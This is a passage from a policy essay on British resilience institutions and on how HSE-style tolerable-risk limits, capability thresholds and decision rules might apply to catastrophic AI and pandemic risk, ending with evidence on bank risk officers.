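Hallett, who chaired the Covid-19 Inquiry, went further in July 2024 and proposed abolishing the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies, which affect every part of government, such as a pandemic or a national power cut. The Cabinet Office would lead instead. She also proposed an independent body, created by law, to advise on preparations and assess them, and asked the government to set it up on a temporary basis within a year.

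The newest proposal comes from the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, which reported in November 2026. It found dozens of mostly unconnected committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in their titles, and concluded that leadership was missing. It recommended a Cabinet minister solely responsible for resilience, a Chief Resilience Officer of permanent secretary rank, and a yearly statement to Parliament by the Prime Minister. In its accompanying news release, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the committee also called for a single national strategy with measurable objectives. Its key recommendations do not include a new independent auditor.

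| Design | Oversight from the centre | Check from outside | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2021 | Chief Risk Officer with an Office for Risk Management | National Extreme Risks Institute | neither exists |
| Lords risk committee, 2021 | Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Chief Risk Officer | audit by independent experts | a Head of Resilience instead; a pilot of expert audit |
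| Institute for Government, 2022 | stronger Cabinet Office unit and a cabinet committee | possible external body | cabinet committee exists; no external body |
| Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024 | Cabinet Office leads on whole-system emergencies | independent body created by law | Cabinet Office shares the lead; ministers refused the body |
| Lords National Resilience Committee, 2026 | Cabinet minister and Chief Resilience Officer | no new auditor among its key recommendations | too recent for a verdict |

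The two posts have similar titles but different purposes. Ord's officer would concentrate on catastrophes, including unprecedented ones, and should give them priority over short-term emergencies. The Chief Resilience Officer would serve a minister whose concerns range from hostile states to the supply of antibiotics. That job is reasonable and politically much easier to defend, but its holder would have the same daily reasons as everyone else to put off work on engineered pandemics. The new proposal's clearest improvement is the officer's higher rank. Ord expected his officer to hold ministers to account, but budgeted a salary of £120,000, which was then the bottom of the pay band just below permanent secretary.

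### What the government agreed to

Ministers responded to the first Lords committee in March 2022 but did not create the office or the officer it had proposed. The resilience strategy they had promised for that spring was late, and the Institute for Government's interviewees suggested that senior figures had not made it a priority. That summer the Cabinet Office split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat into the COBR Unit, which handled crises, and the Resilience Directorate, which worked on longer-term preparation. The COBR Unit was named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers meet in an emergency.

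The government published the strategy in December 2022 as the *UK Government Resilience Framework*. It promised a Head of Resilience to guide good practice and set standards, a resilience academy to train people, and an annual statement to Parliament. The new post resembled the training and advisory part of Ord's second line, but it had no power to assign risks to ministers and no independent person to report to. The government did not add either in its further reply to the Lords in January 2023.

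A Labour government took office in July 2024 and replied to the Covid-19 Inquiry in January 2025. It agreed that central government needed to be stronger and more directive on whole-system risks. It rejected a single strategy for the whole UK as unwieldy, partly because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run many of the services involved. It had already set up a cabinet committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), chaired by the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister. The Institute for Government had suggested that minister for the role two years earlier.

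In its follow-up of July 2025, the UK Government (2025) rejected Hallett's two boldest ideas. It decided to keep lead departments, with the Cabinet Office as co-leader for whole-system risks. It accepted that it needed more independent scrutiny to guard against groupthink, but did not consider a new statutory body necessary and promised panels of outside experts instead. On the same day it published the *Resilience Action Plan*, which aims to keep assessing how resilient the country is, help the whole of society prepare, and strengthen the public bodies that deal with emergencies.

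### Which of the three lines exists now

Britain has a first line, since every risk in the NSRA has a lead department. The official guide to which department leads on what is the Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), last updated on 26 November 2026. On the same day, the Cabinet Office published its *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), which explains in 79 pages what a lead department must do at each stage, from identifying a risk to recovering from a disaster. Ministers had promised it by the end of 2025. Before it came out, auditors had no common published standard for judging whether a department had fallen short. The government has also set up specialist bodies to work on AI and biological threats, but not as part of Ord's design.

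Formally assigning a risk to someone does not guarantee that anybody spends money on it. *Risk management in government*, published by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, on 18 November 2026, found that many public bodies had strengthened their arrangements, but that most of the progress was in tools, frameworks and processes. Public bodies varied widely in how far they used risk management to make decisions, respond to emerging threats, or deal with risks that cross organisational boundaries. Extreme risks are both emerging and shared among departments, so weaknesses in the last two areas are especially serious for them.

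A second line exists too, though it may differ from what Ord had in mind. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the plan's first year, describes a new COBR Directorate, formed in 2025 by merging the crisis unit with the Resilience Directorate. The merger reversed the 2022 split. It has practical advantages, since people who have managed an emergency know which plans failed, but it also puts long-term work back in the same directorate as urgent work. In the year to July 2026 the COBR system dealt with heatwaves, three storms, two terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak, a hantavirus outbreak on a ship and a war in the Middle East. The long-term work probably suffered at least a little as a result.

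The directorate now meets its departmental counterparts on boards for each catastrophic risk, and unresolved problems go up to the cabinet committee. In 2026 the government also used a red team, a group whose job is to attack assumptions, on its internal review of 23 response capabilities. These arrangements provide real oversight, and more than existed in 2021. But the UK Government has also made the Cabinet Office co-lead each whole-system risk and write the central operational plan for it, with the lead department's support. The overseers therefore help to write the plans they oversee, such as the one for a national power cut. To avoid the same conflict, some banks let their Chief Risk Officer veto loans but not approve them.

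A strong third line is more important because the second is not fully detached, but the third is the least developed. The promised panels would examine whole-system risks one at a time, reading the plans and interviewing the officials. Each panel would have a chair from outside government. The government would publish the conclusions and what it had done in response, except for anything classified. The UK Government expected the panels to start work in April 2026.

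That month an MP asked which plans the UK Resilience Academy, which organises the panels, had scrutinised in the past year. The written answer from Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis, *UK Resilience Academy* (Jarvis, 2026), mentioned a pilot in December 2025 but did not name a plan. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office again described the pilot as preparation for the full programme. It listed having "committed to convene" the panels among the things it had done over the year, although it had already made that commitment the year before.

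Even if the panels ran on schedule, they would not be fully independent. The Cabinet Office instructs the academy to convene them, and they assess plans that the Cabinet Office co-wrote. No law requires the panels, so a future minister could let them lapse without a vote. The National Audit Office is far more independent, because its head is an officer of the House of Commons whom ministers cannot dismiss. But it covers all central government spending, so it examines any particular danger only occasionally. It published its main study of pandemic preparedness in November 2021, 20 months after the first lockdown.

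### Does a central officer sharpen accountability?

The dispute over a Chief Risk Officer is about what departments would do once the post existed. The UK Government argues that lead departments have the expertise, contacts and practical tools, and that duplicating their duties at the centre of government would leave people unsure whom to deal with. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply while other ministries looked after hospitals and schools. A second group of officials with its own views on how to restart power stations would hinder that work.

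More worryingly, ministers might use the officer to deflect blame. Ord calls the officer the "single point of accountability" for managing extreme risks across government, and he also says that departments must own those risks. An expert in risk management will see no contradiction, because accountability for the system differs from accountability for each risk in it. But after a disaster, a minister could easily say that the Chief Risk Officer should have spotted the problem. Ministers answer to Parliament and can lose their jobs over a failure. If the blame moves to an official, Parliament has less power over the ministers who set the budget.

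Covid-19 is evidence that the lead-department model does not keep accountability clear either, even with no Chief Risk Officer to shift responsibility to. The Institute for Government found that departments had failed to plan for closing schools or supporting the economy, although a pandemic was near the top of the government's own list of risks. The health department owned the risk, but the education department was responsible for closing schools and the Treasury for paying people to stay at home. Each could reasonably regard a pandemic as another department's responsibility.

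That shows that the old arrangement failed, but not that an officer would have closed the gaps. Much depends on what the officer could do if a minister took no notice. A bank's risk officer can go to the board, which can sack the chief executive. The British government's nearest equivalent to a board is the Cabinet, but its members run the departments the officer would inspect. The Prime Minister decides which minister does what, so Ord's officer could assign risks to ministers only with the Prime Minister's backing. Ord recognises this when he asks for "strong and vocal support" from politicians, but such support doesn't last when prime ministers change as often as they did in 2022, when Britain had three.

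The civil service's system of written directions would be a better model. A permanent secretary who thinks a minister's spending plan is improper, unworkable or poor value can ask for a direction. The minister can still go ahead, but must give the order in writing, and the National Audit Office and a parliamentary committee are informed. The decision stays with the minister and becomes harder to disown. A Chief Risk Officer with a similar power could tell a minister that a plan was inadequate and require the minister to either improve it or sign a refusal. The officer would have no say over the plan itself, but after a disaster the signed refusal would show who had declined to act.

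A central officer who had such a power and owned no risks would probably sharpen accountability. Without that power, Ord's critics may well be right, since an officer with a grand title who cannot force an answer is easy to blame. Blame can also be shifted under the present arrangement. When the Cabinet Office and a department jointly lead on a pandemic, each can say afterwards that the other was in charge. The new expectations for lead departments may reduce this problem by setting out who does what, but they cannot ensure that ministers pay attention.

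The Lords' proposal for a Cabinet minister solves the problem of standing, because a minister can argue with colleagues as an equal and answer to Parliament for the result. It does less to stop other ministers from shedding responsibility, since they could treat resilience as the new minister's problem. The more useful part of the proposal may be to have the Prime Minister give the yearly statement to Parliament, which the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster gives at present. A Prime Minister who had told Parliament each year that the country was ready for a pandemic would find it hard to blame anyone else if it was not.

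### Two precedents for independent scrutiny

Britain has twice created outside bodies to judge governments on matters where ministers have an incentive to be optimistic. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), founded in 2010, took over the official economic forecasts from the Treasury. It has only a few dozen staff, so Ord's institute would not be unreasonably small. Ord admires the OBR for checking its old forecasts against what happened and reporting the errors, and he would like people who estimate the chances of disasters to do the same.

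Floods are frequent enough to test a forecast, but catastrophes are too rare. An outside body could still check claims that can be tested sooner, such as whether a department had bought the protective equipment it promised, or whether an exercise showed that a plan worked. The government held the largest pandemic exercise in British history in autumn 2025, and the Cabinet Office aims to release its report in winter 2026. A body with a legal right to the results could have published its own account much earlier.

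In September 2022 the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Investors sold government bonds, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and Kwarteng was out of office within three weeks. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to stop governments from making large fiscal announcements without the OBR's assessment. Investors would not sell bonds because a minister had skipped a review of the plan for an engineered pandemic, so a resilience body would need similar legal protection from the start.

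The Climate Change Committee is a closer match, because it deals with a slow danger whose worst effects will come after the next election. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, it recommends limits on British emissions and reports to Parliament on progress, and the government must reply. Ministers who choose a different limit must publish their reasons. Governments led by both main parties put the first six limits into law at the level the committee recommended.

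The same committee also reviews how well the country is preparing for floods, heat and drought, but with much less success. It has reported for years that preparations are inadequate, and their pace has changed little. The committee is equally expert and independent in both areas, but the law sets a numerical target for emissions and has no equivalent for preparedness, so a minister can answer criticism with a list of work under way.

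A statutory resilience body could be as independent as Hallett wanted and still struggle to show that a plan was inadequate, because no minister has set in advance how much risk of catastrophe the country should accept.

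## How much risk from a technology should a government accept?

Britain has had limits of this kind for nuclear power stations and chemical works for decades. In 1986 Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. In the resulting document, HSE said that applying the word "tolerable" to industrial risk was new. In 2001 HSE published a version for industry in general, *Reducing risks, protecting people*. In June 2025 HSE was moving this framework to its website and had no plans to change the principles.

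### Limits for one person and for a whole town

HSE sorts risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity going. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and inspectors usually leave them alone. Risks in the middle region are tolerable, and people put up with them because they want something the activity provides, such as jobs or electricity. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which applies the same framework, states in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that tolerating a risk means keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible.

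According to HSE, a worker's yearly risk of death should not exceed 1 in 1,000, except in a few unusual occupations. For members of the public, who bear the risk for the sake of society as a whole, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for both groups.

The upper limits are lenient. Someone who spent 40 years in a job at the workers' limit would have about a 4 per cent chance of being killed by it. HSE says the limits "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do much better. The yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in construction in 1999/2000, and about 1 in 1.5 million for the public from domestic gas in the late 1990s.

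Limits on individual risk do not distinguish between deaths that happen one at a time and a disaster that kills many people at once. Suppose that each of the 5,000 people in a town has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year because of a nearby plant. That could mean one death every two years on average, or an accident once in 10,000 years that kills everyone in the town. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for accidents at a single major industrial site. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years.

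This figure came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations stood close to homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE took that judgement as its benchmark. It warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit very different risks, such as a dam bursting.

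Nuclear regulators are stricter than HSE. ONR sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, and an objective of 1 in 10 million a year, below which it generally stops pressing for improvements. If HSE's criterion were extended in proportion, the tolerable risk of an accident killing 100 people would be 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the nuclear limit.

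Other countries differ far more than that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of the limits that regulators set on the yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities considered anything above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office set the limit at 1 in a billion. A government that wanted to copy an established limit would find ones that differ by a factor of 100,000.

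### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a company meets these limits, British law requires it to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as equivalent to making them as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. An employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

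The courts have not said how large a disproportion is "gross". ONR judges each case separately, but starts from evidence given to the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks.

The chlorine plant described earlier shows what difference this makes. With one shut-off valve, gas would reach the town about once in 25,000 years. If a release would kill 50 people, the plant is already well within HSE's limit. A second valve would cut the frequency to about once in 230,000 years, preventing an average of 0.0018 deaths a year. If society values preventing a death at £2 million (another invented figure), the valve is worth about £3,600 a year. If it cost £10,000 a year, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject it. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to fit it, because the most it could be required to spend rises to about £36,000 a year.

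Inspectors seldom need this arithmetic. They begin with "relevant good practice", the precautions that regulators already recognise as satisfying the law, and ask what more the company could do. This works well for chlorine, but a new technology has little established practice to start from. Critics also find ALARP vague and think it discourages innovation. For extreme risks, it has the advantage of requiring companies to keep looking for improvements even when nobody can calculate the exact risk.

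### What the limits would mean for AI

HSE's limits are yearly, whereas most estimates of existential risk cover a century or have no deadline. Ord's 1 in 10 for an existential catastrophe from AI, for example, covers a hundred years. If the yearly chance *p* is constant, then

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.9, \qquad p = 1 - 0.9^{1/100} \approx 0.00105,$$

or about 1 in 950 a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, this would also be each person's yearly risk of death from it. It is about ten times the limit for the public and slightly above the limit for workers.

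The second row below applies the same conversion to an estimate from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. The question had no time limit, so spreading the median over a century is an assumption.

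| Estimate | Over a century | Per year | Compared with the public limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (Ord) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 950 | 10 times higher |
| AI (median of researchers) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,950 | 5 times higher |
| Engineered pandemics (Ord) | 1 in 30 | 1 in 2,950 | 3 times higher |
| Nuclear war (Ord) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times lower |
| All natural causes (Ord) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 100 times lower |

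Britain already limits the yearly risk from industry to 1 in 10,000, which adds up to about 1 per cent over a century. AI would exceed that limit if its chance of killing everyone this century were more than 1 per cent, but not if it were 1 in 1,000. Much of the disagreement about whether AI is too dangerous is about this probability, and with enough evidence people could settle it without agreeing on a new limit.

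The risk of death is lower than the table implies, because people might survive an existential catastrophe such as a permanent loss of control. On the other hand, the danger may be concentrated in the years when developers first build very capable systems. If all of Ord's 1 in 10 risk fell within 20 years, the yearly risk in that period would be about 1 in 190.

HSE's limits are also meant for a particular activity, whereas Ord's estimate covers every AI developer in the world. If ten companies each imposed a risk of 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators of rocket launches dealt with a similar problem. The regulators used to allow a risk of about 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), but replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three. A government that wanted to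 limit the risk from AI would likewise have to set a total and decide how much of it each company could use.

The criterion for large accidents gives a far stricter result. HSE has no version of it for the death of a whole population, so the following is only an illustration. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, then for the roughly 69 million people in the UK it is

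$$\frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{50}{69{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-10}$$

a year, or once in 6.9 billion years. Ord's estimate for AI is about 7 million times higher.

That calculation applies a criterion for one industrial site to an entire technology. It also assumes that a death counts the same in a large accident as in a small one, and it leaves out deaths abroad. Starting from the nuclear limit would make the result ten times stricter, and counting the whole world's population would make it more than a hundred times stricter. The result also looks odd beside natural dangers, because Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids and comets, about 1 in 100 million a year, is about 70 times higher than this limit. The individual limit is probably the better guide, because it doesn't require extrapolating from 50 deaths to 69 million.

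No test could verify that a technology met the stricter figure. To be 95 per cent confident that a yearly probability is below 1 in *N*, observers need about 3*N* years without the event, or about 21 billion years for this figure. Verifying even the ordinary limit for the public would take 30,000 years. Engineers can calculate such figures instead, as they do for aircraft, but the calculation may contain a mistake. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, it cannot justify much confidence in a figure of 1 in 6.9 billion. Ord and two colleagues made this point about particle accelerators in a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*.

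Numerical targets are even harder to apply to deliberate attacks. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to security, because an "intelligent adversary" plans and adapts, unlike a faulty pump. It instead makes a qualitative judgement about the threat, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and what an attack could do. Engineered pandemics and the misuse of AI are largely risks of this kind, so even a regulator with long experience of numerical targets might not use them for these risks.

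### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers mostly avoid the problem by measuring what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a government might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of cyberattack by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards.

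A model's capabilities are only a proxy for its risk. The danger from a model that can help make a weapon also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society can defend itself. But a developer can test a model's capabilities before release, and has no comparable way to count the people who would use it to make a weapon.

A risk threshold can still help a developer decide where to put a capability threshold. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic, and analysts expect 200 people a year to make a serious attempt. The model may then add at most 1 in 2 million to each person's chance of success, which no experiment could measure directly. But if an attack takes five steps, and success at each is independent of the others, that limit corresponds to a success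 rate of about 5.5 per cent per step, since 0.055⁵ is about 1 in 2 million. Researchers could measure that rate with a few hundred volunteers doing harmless versions of the tasks. If volunteers using the model succeeded more than 5.5 per cent of the time, the developer would add safeguards or hold the model back.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If people who manage one step usually manage all five, the true chance of success could approach 5.5 per cent, roughly 100,000 times what the government meant to allow. An error in the number of attackers matters much less. With 2,000 attackers instead of 200, the rate per step would fall only from 5.5 to 3.5 per cent.

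Koessler and colleagues recommend this indirect approach. They think risk thresholds are better in principle, because they apply directly to harm and let a company compare cyberattacks and biological dangers in the same units. But estimates of the risk from AI are so unreliable that a company under pressure could easily produce a low one. They therefore want developers to use risk thresholds when setting capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds until the estimates improve.

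That seems right as long as developers do the first part. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. Such a threshold may be too strict or too lax, and nobody can tell which. Ziosi and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2026, and noted that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that do not show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights.

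Regulators have often used a cruder proxy, the amount of computing used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. A developer knows this number early and can hardly dispute it, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need closer examination.

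Many developers also measure how much risk a new model adds to a baseline of existing risk. This is reasonable when the baseline is fixed. European transport regulators similarly require new systems to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. AI companies, however, choose different baselines, including their competitors' latest models. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the risk could reach 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases, even though each release looked acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise this way undetected.

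### Expected value, precaution and maximin

Someone still has to choose the limit, and the main rules for choosing it differ most when applied to catastrophes. One example is a technology that would save 100,000 lives but has some chance of killing all 69 million people in the country.

A government that compares expected costs and benefits should approve the technology if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 690. This rule accounts for benefits, which matters because people also die when a useful technology arrives late. But under it, the government would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, which many people would find outrageous. HSE objects on similar grounds that such rules "do not impose an upper bound on risk". Applying these rules also requires an estimate of the probability. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000, the government should refuse on the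 first estimate and approve on the second.

The benefits can be just as hard to estimate. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, since the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in a company's revenue.

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where reliable probabilities are lacking. Under the mild version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Few people object to that. Stronger versions require whoever wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong principle, applied consistently, forbids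 everything, because banning a technology is also risky. For example, a ban on advanced AI might delay a vaccine.

British law has occasionally prohibited a hazard altogether. In 1967, Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because nobody could reliably control exposure to it. Substitutes were available, so society lost little from the ban. A ban on frontier AI would mean giving up much more, and people who wanted its benefits could not simply switch to something else.

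Maximin is simpler and more extreme. The decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example, approval could kill 69 million people while refusal leaves 100,000 unsaved, so under maximin the government should refuse even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion. In a 1975 paper, the economist John Harsanyi showed how strange this rule is with the example of someone with a dull job in New York, who would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago because the plane might crash.

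In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner drew on conditions from John Rawls to defend a narrower use of maximin. He argued that it makes sense when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and risk an unacceptable outcome if they gamble. The threats must also be realistic. The flight to Chicago fails the first condition because its probabilities are well known. Extreme risk from AI meets some of the conditions, but a person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the gains AI could bring. Maximin also gives no clear answer if refusing a technology has its own worst case, such as a natural pandemic that better technology would have stopped.

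HSE's framework is a workable compromise between these rules. The upper limits protect each person regardless of the benefits, and below them the ALARP test weighs costs against benefits but favours safety. When uncertainty is high, HSE is also prepared to give more weight to the severity of the consequences than to their likelihood. That seems right for extinction, because extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can end an unnecessary delay, although it cannot undo the deaths the delay caused.

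A government can also look for policies that do tolerably well whatever the probabilities turn out to be. In robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, analysts test each option against many plausible futures. Ziosi and colleagues note that the method's suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

### Fat tails

Expected-value calculations are also difficult when the probability of a disaster falls more slowly than its death toll rises. Suppose there is a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident only five times less likely. An accident that kills 1,000 people then causes 10 expected deaths a year, one that kills 10,000 causes 20, and so on up to 640 for one that kills a billion. With this fat-tailed risk, just over half of all expected deaths come from the largest accident, which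 nobody has ever seen. If each tenfold increase made an accident a hundred times less likely, the expected deaths would fall from 10 to 1 to 0.1, and analysts could safely ignore the largest accidents. Analysts may not be able to tell from a record of small accidents which pattern applies.

Harvard economist Martin Weitzman examined an extreme case of this problem in a 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Scientists have limited evidence about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so their uncertainty about extreme warming has a fat tail. Economists also usually assume that an extra pound is worth more to people the poorer they are, with no upper limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that, under these two assumptions, the expected value of securing a little more consumption in a ruined future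 can be infinite. This seems to imply that society should give up almost everything today to obtain it. Weitzman did not recommend such a sacrifice, but concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on the analyst's assumptions about disasters nobody has observed.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the infinity appears only if the tail is fat enough and people would pay without limit to avoid even the smallest chance of extinction, which is not how they treat the risk from asteroids. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, added that if there is a limit to how bad a catastrophe can be, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. He and Ian Martin later showed that society cannot assess catastrophes one at a time, because a country might sensibly pay a tenth of its income to avert any one of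 fifteen disasters but could not do so for all of them.

These replies remove the infinity, but they are less effective against Weitzman's more modest conclusion, because the largest case still dominates the example above even though deaths are capped at a billion. An analyst who leaves out that case because the evidence is poor in effect gives it a probability of zero. It would be better to calculate the answer under several assumptions about the tail and show ministers how much it changes.

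### Who may accept a risk for everybody else?

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds for AI. Without them, developers accept risk on the public's behalf whenever they train or release a model, and they may not say how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer's framework at 7 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, because the company had never stated one explicitly.

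In Britain, several bodies share decisions about industrial risk. Parliament approves the law, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises ministers on it after consulting employers, unions and other groups. A company that creates a risk must control it, and needs HSE's consent before starting certain activities that could be especially dangerous. At Canvey Island, elected ministers accepted a specific risk after Parliament had discussed the estimates, so voters who disagreed knew whom to hold responsible.

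Regulators also recognise that they cannot judge some matters. ONR decides whether a site is safe enough, but says it has neither the legal authority nor the knowledge to weigh considerations such as national security. The claim that a country must build powerful AI before its rivals do is one such consideration. It may be a good reason to accept more risk, but ministers should argue for it openly and separately, so that it does not lower the safety estimate unnoticed.

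Layfield thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and the public considers more than expected deaths. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The historic risk from such activities was low, but public consultation supported a licensing scheme of a kind normally reserved for much more dangerous work, and the government introduced one. HSE regarded the scheme as a legitimate expression of how much care people expect from those who look after their children, though an economist might call it a poor use of money.

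Experts can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, however roughly, while citizens say how much risk they would accept for faster medical progress, or whether a catastrophe that threatens everyone is worse than the same number of deaths in separate events. Researchers whom Ziosi and colleagues cite have proposed that panels drawn from different groups help set the risk criteria for AI.

Even a well-informed national government represents only some of the people at risk. The UK Parliament can accept a danger on behalf of the British public, who can vote its members out, but it has no such mandate from people in Kenya or Brazil, who would die in the same catastrophe.

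## Does risk management reduce harm in the industries that use it?

The reformers in Britain mostly assume that these methods already work in industry. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that the three lines of defence were "industry best practice" and complained that the government had left them out. The three lines are certainly common practice, but it is harder to show that they prevent disasters, because cautious firms tend to be safer anyway and may also be the ones that hire powerful risk officers.

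Banks provide the best evidence on whether risk management reduces harm, because they publish a good deal about who runs their risk function and their daily share prices reflect how worried investors are.

### Strong and weak risk functions in American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. They used six measures to score the strength of each bank's risk function for each year from 1994 to 2009. Four concern the Chief Risk Officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee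 met more often than average.

They measured each bank's tail risk, the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 per cent. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher had 5.4 to 13.2 per cent lower tail risk the next year, depending on the statistical model, so its shares would lose about 4.1 to 4.4 per cent on a typical bad day instead of 4.7. In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored well beforehand also had fewer bad loans and higher profits, and a score one standard deviation higher went with 10.6 per cent lower tail risk.

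These differences are useful but modest, and a strong risk function may not have caused all of them. The 13.2 per cent figure comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, which rules out a permanently cautious culture as the explanation. But a bank might respond to a scare by both cutting its risks and promoting its risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that this could not fully explain the results, though they accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

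By 2008 every bank in the sample had a Chief Risk Officer or an equivalent, up from 40 per cent in 1994, so having one can't explain why some banks came through the crisis better than others. The officer's rank and pay might. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) similarly found that, among up to 372 American banks, those whose Chief Risk Officer reported directly to the board performed better in the crisis. This gives some support to Ord's idea of giving a government officer a second person to report to.

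### What happened when the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a Chief Risk Officer. Some banks already had both, which created something close to an experiment. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared these banks with those that had to change. If committees and officers reduce risk, it should have fallen more at the banks that had to change.

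The Dodd-Frank requirement did not reduce risk at the banks it covered. The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and summarised the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). They ran 120 versions of the analysis, using several measures of risk and a second comparison between banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold. Risk was significantly lower in 3 per cent of the versions, which is no more than chance would produce, significantly higher in 14 per cent, and not significantly different in the rest.

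This is the better test of cause and effect, but its question is narrower. It shows what happens when a reluctant bank has to create a post, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the holder had. The Act also introduced stress tests and trading limits, and Balasubramanyan and colleagues accept that these might have masked a small effect.

Risk fell at banks in general after the Act. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) reports that when Congress relaxed supervision in 2018, risk rose again at the large banks that benefited, as did their profits. Outside supervision seems to have made more difference than changes to banks' internal organisation.

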